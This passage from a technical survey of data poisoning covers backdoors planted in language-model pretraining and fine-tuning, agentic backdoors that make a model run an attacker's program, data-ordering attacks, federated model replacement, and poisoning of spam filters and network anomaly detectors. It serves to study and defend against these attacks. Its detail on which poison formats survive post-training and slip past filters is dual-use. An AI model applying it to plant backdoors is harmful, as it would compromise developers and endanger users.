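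Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can learn another model's habits from such lists if both started with the same parameters. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

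They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so training can attribute the German to either one, and attributing it to the task requires a smaller change. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. Write $n_p$ and $n_c$ for the numbers of poisoned and clean samples, and $q$ for how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The fraction of the trait that appears with the trigger is

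$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are constants for how strongly training resists attributing the poisoned behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and $c$ is much larger. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, $L$ is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned samples alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean samples added. As clean data increases further, $L$ approaches $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned samples.

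The regression has limits that matter for pretraining. Unrelated clean data ($q=0$) doesn't increase $L$. In the experiments, the effect also weakened when training batches contained less than one poisoned sample on average, a case the regression doesn't cover. The poison in Souly's largest runs was far sparser than that. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier, so their result is more relevant to how a developer should test suspicious data than to the 250 documents. A developer who trains a model on the suspicious samples alone could find nothing wrong with them.

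### Early, late or spread throughout

To test whether poison works better at a particular point in pretraining, Souly's team took copies of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches. They trained each copy on up to ten fully poisoned batches, using the same learning rate. All three learned to switch to German after about four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already been trained on.

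A batch held 1,024 samples, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. The different backdoors may explain part of the gap, but packing the poison together probably also made each sample less effective. In the experiments with mixed batches, a model needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained a higher proportion of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how many successive updates include some poison. Spreading a hundred poisoned samples over ten batches, instead of putting them all in one, lets them affect ten updates.

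In fine-tuning experiments on Llama, the researchers compared three ways of ordering the poisoned and clean samples. The attack worked best when they shuffled the poison evenly through the data. When all the poison came first, later training on clean samples mostly removed the backdoor, and 100,000 clean samples reduced its success rate almost to zero. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 poisoned samples and the learning rate stayed constant. But many training runs lower the learning rate over time, and when the researchers did this, late poison had little effect because the last updates were so small.

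In one case, twenty poisoned samples left a backdoor when they came before the clean data but not when they came after it, although clean training normally weakens the effect of earlier poison. The researchers guess that the clean fine-tuning had made the behaviour harder to learn, but say they have no good explanation.

In these experiments, poisoning worked best with the arrangement that ordinary shuffling of a stored dataset produces. The attacker can't control that shuffling, which suggests that choosing the moment doesn't always help. However, the team fixed the poisoned samples in advance. An attacker who adapted each sample to the model's current state might benefit more from good timing.

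### What later training removes

The German backdoor faded slowly when Pythia's pretraining continued on clean data. The researchers followed three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches for at least 1,700 further updates. All three started with nearly perfect success rates but declined at different speeds, and one that fell faster than another at first had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 updates. The researchers drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last because they had so few cases.

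Some clean training can even help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. Right after heavy poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger, and a tester might have noticed these mistakes. Further clean training quickly corrected them, while the real trigger lost its effect only gradually.

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, a stage known as *post-training* or alignment. Souly's team imitated this stage by fine-tuning the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero.

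That training was unusually well targeted, because the examples taught the opposite of the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does couldn't design such examples. The team also didn't put the models poisoned with 250 documents through post-training, so the study doesn't show whether the gibberish backdoor would have survived it.

The best evidence that poisoning from pretraining might survive later training comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. None of this later data was poisoned, and the attackers didn't know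 what conversation format the finished chatbot would use.

Three of the four attacks by Zhang and colleagues persisted. With the first, some models still responded to every prompt with gibberish after the trigger. The second, also a backdoor, made models repeat the private text in their instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, it leaked more of that text than a hand-written attack did on clean models. The third used no trigger and made models favour one product over another, or favour false comparisons such as California being larger than Texas. The fourth was meant to make a chatbot obey harmful requests after a trigger. It often made the answers incoherent, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent evidence that it made the models less safe. A later summary by Abbas and colleagues wrongly lists obeying harmful requests among the effects that persisted.

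The difference may come from what post-training covers. It includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, which directly counter the fourth attack, but it is unlikely to include the trigger that produces gibberish.

Zhang's team also tested the gibberish backdoor with less poison. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and at 0.001% the backdoor still survived post-training. That smallest effective share was about 1 million tokens, a little over twice the amount in Souly's 250 documents. But every model in Zhang's study trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiments couldn't show whether the share of poison or the absolute amount mattered.

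Souly's team tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and clean training weakened or nearly removed some of their backdoors, so the results don't show that 250 documents can permanently corrupt a language model of any size. The poisoning also left the models' general abilities largely intact. The poisoned Pythia scored within about one percentage point of the clean one on standard tests.

### From gibberish to commands

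In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex and dangerous behaviour than producing gibberish. They trained models to work as *agents*, which carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that made the models download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, all with clean data.

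The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in an ordinary request from someone who works there. The table shows results after all training stages, with 0.1% of pretraining tokens poisoned. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command.

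| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt would be lower than these figures, although an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger may need only one success. Post-training did almost nothing to remove the stronger backdoor. In the largest model, the backdoor worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training.

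The form of the poisoned documents affected how well the attack worked. Zhang's team had written theirs as conversations for the model to imitate. Hu's team did this too, but also wrote documents that stated, in the style of a technical manual or change log, that the trigger calls for the command. With the file-path trigger in the largest model, these statements produced the 92.7% success rate, while the conversations produced 3.2%. The researchers suggest that later training can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. The statements are also harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing.

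The poison made up 0.1% of the dataset, or 500,000 documents of about 200 tokens each, far more than 250. With only 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with all 500,000 documents. The smaller amount is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish in Souly's models, so a more complicated action that has to survive post-training may need far more poison. But this comparison uses only one training run at each level, and Hu and colleagues didn't test the stronger trigger with less poison.

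### Larger models and real datasets

Hu's attack worked better on larger models, which would make the largest systems more vulnerable if the trend continued. By contrast, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models kept less of a planted preference, such as favouring Boeing over Airbus, after supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining with 0.1% poison shifted the preferences of their smallest model (65 million parameters) by 18.6 percentage points and those of their largest (1.3 billion) by 19.0. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of this shift and the largest 2.6, although the larger models had trained on more poisoned text in total because their datasets were bigger.

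The two studies differ in several ways, including the behaviour, the fine-tuning data and whether there was a trigger, so either trend could be specific to its setting. Zhang's team found that larger models were more vulnerable to leaking private text but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Souly and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and others in which backdoors persisted better in larger models, but those backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

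Souly's main experiment held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the pretraining dataset grew, and none of these 2026 studies repeats it. The pretrained models in Hu's and Graf's experiments are also all smaller than 13 billion parameters. Commercial models often train on much more text per parameter. Zhang's models copied the design of the original OLMo models but trained on 100 billion tokens, only about 5% of OLMo's dataset. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that making a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish with 250 documents doesn't prove that the same number could teach a frontier model a more complex behavior, such as stealing data.

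Souly and colleagues also placed their documents directly in the training set, so they didn't test whether such documents would get past a developer's filters. Graf's team simulated posting poison in website comments, then collecting and filtering those comments, and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in a training set. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would therefore need to try roughly 190,000 pages. The team also tested a newer kind of processing, in which a language model rewrites web text before training. The rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

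## Interference inside the training run: batch order and federated learning

In Graf's simulation, most attempts to get a poisoned comment into a training set failed, and the attacker could not control how training used the comments that got in. An attacker who can interfere with the training run itself may not need poisoned samples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) attacked models by choosing which samples the training algorithm used next, without changing any sample or label.

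### Why order changes the result

Most neural networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which updates the parameters in one small step per batch, as in learning from a stream. With a stored dataset, the training software first shuffles the samples and divides them into small batches. It computes each batch's gradient using the parameters from the previous step, and it usually reshuffles the samples before the next epoch.

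Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, currently at 0. Batch A has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1, and batch B has the loss $\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at −1. With a step size of 0.5, A moves $\theta$ to 0.5 and B then moves it to −0.25. If B goes first, $\theta$ ends at +0.25. The later batch has more influence here because the earlier one moves $\theta$ away from the later batch's minimum, which makes the later gradient larger.

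More generally, let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the two gradients at the starting point, and let $H_B$ describe how B's gradient changes as the parameters move. After a step on A and then one on B, the parameters are approximately

$$\theta-\beta(g_A+g_B)+\beta^2H_B\,g_A$$

where $\beta$ is the step size. Only the last term depends on the order. It is small for a single pair of batches because $\beta$ is small, but a training run takes thousands of steps. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) explains that order doesn't affect the final solution if the loss is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley. A neural network's loss has many valleys, and the order of the batches can determine which one training reaches.

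### Clean samples that imitate poison

An attacker can use clean data to push a model in a chosen direction. At each step, the attacker works out the gradient that a poisoned batch $P$ would produce, then looks for a batch $C$ of clean samples with nearly the same gradient:

$$\min_{C\subset S_{\text{train}}}\ \lVert\nabla_\theta L(C;\theta_t)-\nabla_\theta L(P;\theta_t)\rVert$$

For example, if the poisoned gradient is $(1,0)$, the attacker can use two clean samples with gradients $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, because their average is $(1,0)$. The model takes the same step as it would on the poisoned sample, although it never trains on that sample. The attacker has to search again at the next step because the gradients change with the parameters.

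The attacker therefore needs access to the software that assembles the batches throughout training. The attacker also has to read the samples and compute gradients, either on the victim's model or on a surrogate. Someone who buys an expired domain has far less access. An attacker with this much access could often alter the samples too, but leaving them alone makes the attack harder to discover. Every file would still match its published hash, and an auditor who reread the whole dataset would find nothing wrong and would need a record of the batches to detect the attack.

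Shumailov and colleagues put the damage from reordering whole batches at 0 to 15%, but it reaches 24 percentage points in their own results on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Reordering lost nearly all its effect when training drew new batches in every epoch. Many training programs already do this, so ordinary shuffling gives some protection as long as the attacker doesn't control it.

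The researchers also planted backdoors, but for this they let the attacker repeat some clean samples and leave others out, which changes how much each sample counts as well as the order. Solans's team imagined a developer with a similar power, who biases a tool by selecting genuine records.

*Let the Neurons Die* (2026), a later study, found a smaller effect from order alone. Its attack put a short, carefully chosen sequence of clean samples at the start of training. This modestly lowered accuracy over five epochs, but the models kept learning. The study also tested altered samples whose gradients push the model the wrong way. Some of those attacks still caused substantial losses after five epochs, even though the attacker had no control over the order. The model recovered in at least one condition, but on this evidence an attacker gains more from changing the data than from only reordering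 it.

*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) studies systems in which several parties train a model together on encrypted or divided data. The protocols keep the data secret if everyone follows the rules, but a party that breaks the rules can alter training steps directly, so it doesn't have to search for clean samples with the right gradient. Some of the attacks require the attacker to know the order of the data, and others don't.

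### What a federated participant can do

Federated learning gives every participant a way to alter training directly. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and returns an *update*, the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. If $n$ devices take part overall and the server selects $m$ of them, the shared model $G$ changes according to

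$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(L_i-G_t)$$

where $L_i$ is the model from device $i$ and $\eta$ is a step size that the server chooses.

A participant who only corrupts local data has to accept whatever update the training software computes from it. The server then averages that update with those of honest devices, which cancel much of its effect. A participant who controls the update itself can simply make it bigger. To replace the shared model with a model $X$ of their own, the attacker submits

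$$\tilde L=G_t+\frac{n}{\eta}(X-G_t)$$

The server multiplies the difference by $\eta/n$, which undoes the enlargement. Near the end of training, the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the new shared model is approximately $X$.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) tested this attack, called *model replacement*, on image recognition and word prediction. In the image experiment, 100 participants trained on CIFAR-10, and the attacker multiplied its update by 100. The backdoor made the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. One malicious update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in a single round, without reducing accuracy on the main task. The success rate declined gradually over later rounds. Corrupting the attacker's data without enlarging the update did not plant the backdoor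 in one round.

The test was narrow because the researchers measured success for each feature on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three photographs. They also arranged the data so that no honest participant had training images with the feature, and they expect the model to forget a backdoor faster when honest participants' data resembles the backdoor data.

Attackers who controlled more participants had more chances to be selected. In the image experiment, 1% of participants submitting malicious updates did as well as 20% corrupting their data. In the word-prediction experiment, the attacker wanted the model to finish a particular sentence with a chosen word. With about 80,000 participants, eight attackers using model replacement were enough for a 50% average success rate. The paper's introduction gives 400 as the number needed for ordinary data poisoning, but its results section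 gives 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000.

Backdoors planted very early in training disappeared quickly because honest participants' large updates in the early rounds overwrote them. Backdoors planted near convergence lasted much longer. In Souly's fine-tuning experiments, late poison did little once the learning rate had fallen, but a federated attacker can choose the size of the malicious update regardless of the learning rate. However, no participant can choose when the server will select them. Pang's team later tested part of their accumulative attack in simulated federated learning.

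### More realistic numbers

Much of the later work on indiscriminate attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20–50% of a few dozen participants, and that the server used every participant in every round. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) considered this implausible for a system such as Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. They argued that an attacker might corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of devices and control the updates from only 0.01%, because controlling updates requires breaking into the device's software.

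| | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Plant a backdoor | Lower accuracy in general |
| Participants | 100 (images), about 83,000 (text) | 1,000 to 34,000 |
| Selected per round | 10 (images), 100 (text) | 25 to 50 |
| Attacker's share | One participant selected once, or repeated attacks with shares such as 1% (images) and 0.01% (text) | Up to 0.01% for false updates and 0.1% for corrupted data in the realistic cases |
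| Server's method | Averaging, with some defences tested separately | Averaging and three robust methods |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on the backdoor task | Fall in the best overall accuracy reached in any round |

Shejwalkar and colleagues report in their paper's introduction that, with plain averaging, corrupted data on 0.1% of devices lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on a handwriting dataset, 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on shopping records. False updates from 0.01% of devices lowered it by 10.0, 3.7 and 9.0 points, respectively. For handwriting, the results section instead gives about 5 points for corrupted data and 2 for false updates. The researchers conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, but elsewhere they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial system. The larger losses here are at least as large as that fall.

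Their measure also makes plain averaging look safer than it may be, because it compares the best accuracy the model reaches in any round with and without the attack. If training goes well for 400 rounds and a malicious update then ruins the model, the score still reflects its accuracy from before the attack. The researchers note that a single selected attacker can stop a plainly averaged model from learning any further.

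The number of devices per round matters for the same reason. If 0.01% of devices are malicious and the server selects 50, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is about 0.5%. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that real systems may select up to 5,000, which raises the chance to about 39%. An attacker who can enlarge an update without limit needs only one malicious device to be selected, so the results Shejwalkar and colleagues report for plain averaging may not carry over to a system that large.

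The evidence for robustness is much stronger when the server limits or filters the updates. With any of the three robust methods tested, attacks using a realistic share of compromised devices lowered accuracy by less than one point. Even when the attacker controlled 1% of devices, most losses stayed below one point. Capping the amount of data each device could contribute also made corrupted data nearly harmless.

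This does not refute the earlier backdoor result, because Shejwalkar's team tested only indiscriminate attacks. The word-prediction backdoor worked with 0.01% of participants compromised. A backdoor targets inputs that few honest participants have, so honest updates counteract it less than they do an indiscriminate attack, which has to overcome them on ordinary inputs.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested both kinds of attack under more practical conditions and found that idealised experiments often overstate the danger. Results varied more between datasets and from round to round, and several attacks that had looked strong either stopped working or noticeably damaged the model's normal performance. To illustrate an unrealistic assumption, they calculated that when ten of 100 devices are selected, an attacker must control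 at least 71 to have a 99% chance that four or more of the ten are malicious. This is a good objection to attacks that need several malicious devices in every round, but model replacement needs only one device in one round.

It is uncertain how many devices an attacker could control. With a billion installations, controlling 0.01% would take 100,000 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a physical device costs about $25, so buying that many would cost $2.5 million before any engineering work. They add that someone who had broken into 100,000 phones could make money more easily through bank fraud or stolen passwords. *XFED* (2026) argues that malware or a compromised software update could reach a significant number of devices, and describes an attack in which the infected devices don't need to communicate with each other. Shejwalkar's team had also considered infected apps, but thought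 that avoiding detection and keeping the malicious code up to date would be expensive. Their argument is persuasive for a criminal who wants money, but weaker for a government that wants to influence what a keyboard suggests.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found that poisoned customer data had no effect when the participants were a few dozen banks or hospitals, even with plain averaging. They dismissed false updates as impractical because these institutions have contracts and professionally maintained software, but they didn't test that claim.

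### The cost of ignoring unusual updates

*Robust aggregation* replaces the plain average with a method that gives extreme updates less influence. Suppose nine devices each submit an update that raises a parameter by 1, and an attacker submits one that raises it by 100. The average is 10.9, but the median is 1. *Norm bounding* shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a limit. With a limit of 2, the average would be 1.1. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each parameter before averaging, and Krum selects the update that lies closest to its neighbours.

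The server can't determine from an update alone whether an unusual participant is malicious. If 92 of 100 phones send an update of 0 for a parameter, and the other eight, which belong to honest speakers of a minority dialect, send an update of 1, the plain average raises the parameter by 0.08. The median leaves it unchanged, as does a trimmed mean that drops the ten highest and ten lowest values. Norm bounding at 1 would keep the speakers' full contribution, but a lower limit would shrink it, and people whose language differs most from the current model's may well send the largest updates.

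Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the median lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% when there was no attack at all. On CIFAR-10, with data spread unevenly across devices, Shejwalkar and colleagues report the following overall accuracies, also without an attack:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several selected updates) | 86.2% |
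| Median | 84.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

These figures are averages over all participants, so they don't show how much minority participants lose. A trimmed mean could make the model worse for the eight dialect speakers without noticeably changing the average, just as the attack on the beekeepers would barely change a lender's overall accuracy.

Some robust methods also make backdoors easier to plant. Krum picks a single update, so the attacker in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments could submit a backdoored model close to the current one, and the server was likely to adopt it whole. The attacker didn't need to enlarge the update. Limiting the size of updates and adding random noise made the backdoor less successful, but the backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a round. Limits and noise strong enough to stop it also greatly reduced the model's accuracy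 on its ordinary task.

Few systems seem to offer these defences. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list, only three include a robust method such as Krum. Some systems also protect privacy with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server, which then can't compare individual updates unless the protocol provides for this. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms don't use secure aggregation, so their operators can look for an update 100 times larger than the rest.

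*FedSurrogate* (2026) proposes a way to discard less of what honest participants contribute. When the server suspects an update, it replaces only the network layers most likely to contain a backdoor with the same layers from a similar, trusted participant, and keeps the rest. A wrongly suspected dialect speaker would still contribute something, but could lose the layers where their update differed most from everyone else's.

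## Systems that keep learning: spam filters, network monitors and a chatbot

A participant in federated learning can influence a model only when the server selects their device. But anyone who can send a message to a system that learns from what it receives while in use has some influence over it. Each time the operators of a spam filter or network monitor retrain it on recent traffic, they repeat collection, labelling and training, and strangers supply much of the data. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) describe an attacker who can add to the training data but can't change or delete other people's messages.

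The operators decide how often the system learns. With *scheduled retraining*, they collect data for a day or a week and then train a new model. Poisoned samples have no effect until that training, so the operators have time to look for them. With *continual retraining*, the system adjusts its parameters after every sample, so an attacker can see the effect of one sample before sending the next. Only continual retraining is vulnerable to stream poisoning. An attack on scheduled retraining is stored-data poisoning, even though the filter is in use while the data is being collected.

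The operators also decide how much old data to keep. A spam filter might train on every stored message, while a network monitor might use only last week's traffic.

### A dictionary in the junk mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker writes the body of each attack message but has little control over the headers. Every attack message enters the training set correctly labelled as spam.

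SpamBayes learns a score for each word $w$ by comparing how common it is in spam and in legitimate mail. If $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of legitimate messages that do, the score is

$$P(w)=\frac{s}{s+h}$$

The filter scores each word from 0, for a word found only in legitimate mail, to 1, for a word found only in spam. It moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, because a few messages are weak evidence. It judges a new message by combining up to 150 of the most informative word scores into a number between 0 and 1. By default, the filter treats a message scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, one scoring above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

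Take a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages in which the word "quarterly" appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. Its score, before the adjustment for rare words, is 0. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, the score becomes

$$\frac{101/5{,}101}{101/5{,}101+10/5{,}000}\approx0.91$$

The score of a more common word, found in 200 legitimate messages and 20 spam messages, would rise from 0.09 to 0.37. The attacker can raise the scores of thousands of words by putting a whole dictionary into each message.

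The researchers tested this on 10,000 real emails, half of them spam. They added attack messages containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a collection of online discussion groups. When the attack messages made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Messages built from an English dictionary did less damage because the dictionary lacks slang and common misspellings. Someone who loses that much legitimate mail will probably turn the filter off and then see all the spam.

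But 1% of the messages understates the poisoning budget, because the attack messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set, or about 86% of all the words the filter learned from. Ignoring very long messages would probably stop this version, although Nelson and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a shorter list of the most common words without losing much effect.

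They also tested a targeted version, like the competitor's attack on the supplier, in which the attack messages contain words likely to appear in one particular email. They added 300 such messages to 5,000 ordinary ones and tried the attack on 20 target emails. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter's decision changed for 60% of the targets. The 300 messages equal 6% of the original training mail, not 16% as the paper states.

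The basic idea of poisoning is older than the 2006 worm-signature attacks that NIST gives as the first examples. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd lowered a spam filter's precision by adding common English words to spam used for training and testing, according to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added an attack that gets spam into the victim's inbox.

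### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson's team proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which measures the effect of each message before the real filter learns from it. The defender trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another with the suspect message added, and compares their decisions on 50 other messages. The defender repeats this with five random samples and rejects the message if it makes the decisions too much worse on average.

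In the first test, each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary ones. The tiny training set makes attack messages easier to detect, because a single message has much more influence among 20 than among 10,000.

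In a later, larger experiment, RONI again caught every dictionary message, but also rejected about 3% of honest mail. When there was no attack, RONI lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% and raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. The testing, which the researchers hadn't optimised, made training roughly a hundred times slower. RONI may also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, which the filter needs to learn from. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, told the SpamBayes mailing list that he already did something similar by intuition when training his filter by hand. An organisation that trains its filter on everyone's mail could hardly do this by hand.

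RONI is much less useful against the targeted attack, because the attack affects an email that hasn't arrived yet and may look nothing like the test messages. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, the defence caught only 25% of the attack messages, and the filter still classified 79% of the targets as spam or unsure.

The team also tried adjusting the filter's two thresholds to compensate for the higher scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but with 1% poison the filter marked almost all the spam "unsure", so the user would still have to sort it by hand.

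### Raising the traffic slowly

A network anomaly detector usually learns only what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic looks different. An attacker who can influence its training data can therefore make a future attack look normal.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied this on traffic from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. Their detector used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which traffic across the whole network varies most. The detector treats variation in those directions as normal. If $y_a(t)$ is the part of the traffic at time $t$ that those directions don't explain, it raises an alarm when

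$$\lVert y_a(t)\rVert^2>Q$$

where $Q$ is a limit calculated from the training data.

The attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. During the week before, the attacker sends extra traffic along that route, adding more when it is already busy, to make its traffic volume vary more. When the operators next retrain the detector, the directions that count as normal will tilt towards this route, so less of the flood will count towards the alarm.

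Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. It missed 24% when the attacker increased average traffic on the links along the route by 10%. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) also considers an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. With the same 10% increase, this attacker evaded detection 38% of the time, but the researchers call such knowledge unrealistic.

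A sudden increase might set off an alarm, and the operators remove flagged traffic before retraining. In a *Boiling Frog* attack, the attacker avoids this by starting with a small amount. The first week's extra traffic passes the detector and enters the next training set, which makes the new detector slightly more tolerant, so the attacker can send more. Although the operators train each detector from scratch, poison from one week still affects which data they keep the next. The 2008 paper reports a 50% chance of evasion when traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks.

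The evidence for the slow attack is weaker than for the one-week version. In the 2009 study, the researchers tested the slow attack on synthetic traffic because six months of real Abilene traffic changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently week to week. They argue that steady traffic should be easy for the detector, so its failure there is serious. That is fair, but an attacker on the real network would also have to deal with changing traffic.

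Their defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure based on medians. For traffic volumes of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60, the standard deviation is 20, but the median distance from the median is 1. The extra traffic has much less influence on which directions count as normal. The researchers report that this greatly reduced the effect of poisoning and barely changed the detector's accuracy when there was no attack.

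### How far an attacker can move the centre

Kloft and Laskov studied a simpler detector that learns after every sample. It tracks the centre $c$ of the traffic it has accepted and raises an alarm if a new point $x$ is more than a distance $r$ from $c$. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request that lies outside this radius. The best strategy is to send points just inside the radius, in the direction of that request. The detector accepts each one, and the centre moves slightly towards the request. This is dynamic poisoning, because the attacker calculates each point from the current centre. The model is simple enough that the best attack can be calculated exactly.

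If the detector remembers everything, each new point counts for less than the one before. Starting with $n$ points, an attacker who sends $i$ points with no honest traffic in between can move the centre by at most

$$D_i\le\ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

where $D_i$ is the distance in radii. If the detector instead keeps its memory at $n$ points by removing an average point for each new one, every attack point has the same effect and the distance is

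$$D_i=\frac{i}{n}$$

For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, these formulas give the following minimum numbers of attack points:

| Distance moved | Remembers everything | Fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 198 | 180 |
| 1 radius | 1,719 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,414 | 5,000 |

Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and Kloft and Laskov argue that removing the oldest point is no safer. They also simulated replacing the stored point most similar to the new one, which they expected to make the attack harder. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and with many measurements per point it moved even faster than under the average rule.

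A detector that remembers everything is very hard to shift far, but it also can't adapt when honest traffic changes. Remembering everything may not help much against real attacks either. Kloft and Laskov collected 2,950 real web requests and examples of 20 kinds of attack on web servers. Typical examples of each kind of attack lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the detector's boundary, and over such short distances the two kinds of memory give almost the same protection.

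An attacker who has to share the stream with honest users faces a much stricter limit. Let $\nu$ be the share of traffic that the attacker controls. Each attack point lies one radius ahead of the centre and pulls it forward, while honest points are on average a distance $D$ behind and pull it back. The forces balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, so on average the centre can move no further than

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

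Kloft and Laskov derived a limit on how far an attacker can move the centre under the average rule, however long the attack lasts. The limit is 0.053 radii for an attacker with 5% of the traffic and one radius for an attacker with half. A larger memory slows the attack but doesn't change the limit.

By this formula, the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. In a simulation, the attack that needed 15.2% succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%, so the formula is quite accurate. A share of 15.2% means about 180 attack requests for every 1,000 honest ones. That many are easy to send to a small website with 1,000 visits a day, but a site with ten million would require 1.8 million attack requests a day.

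The formula assumes that the detector keeps learning from all honest traffic. As the centre moves, some honest requests fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore suggest monitoring the rate of false alarms. If it exceeds a chosen limit $\alpha$, the operators restore an earlier model and pause learning. The limit on the attacker becomes

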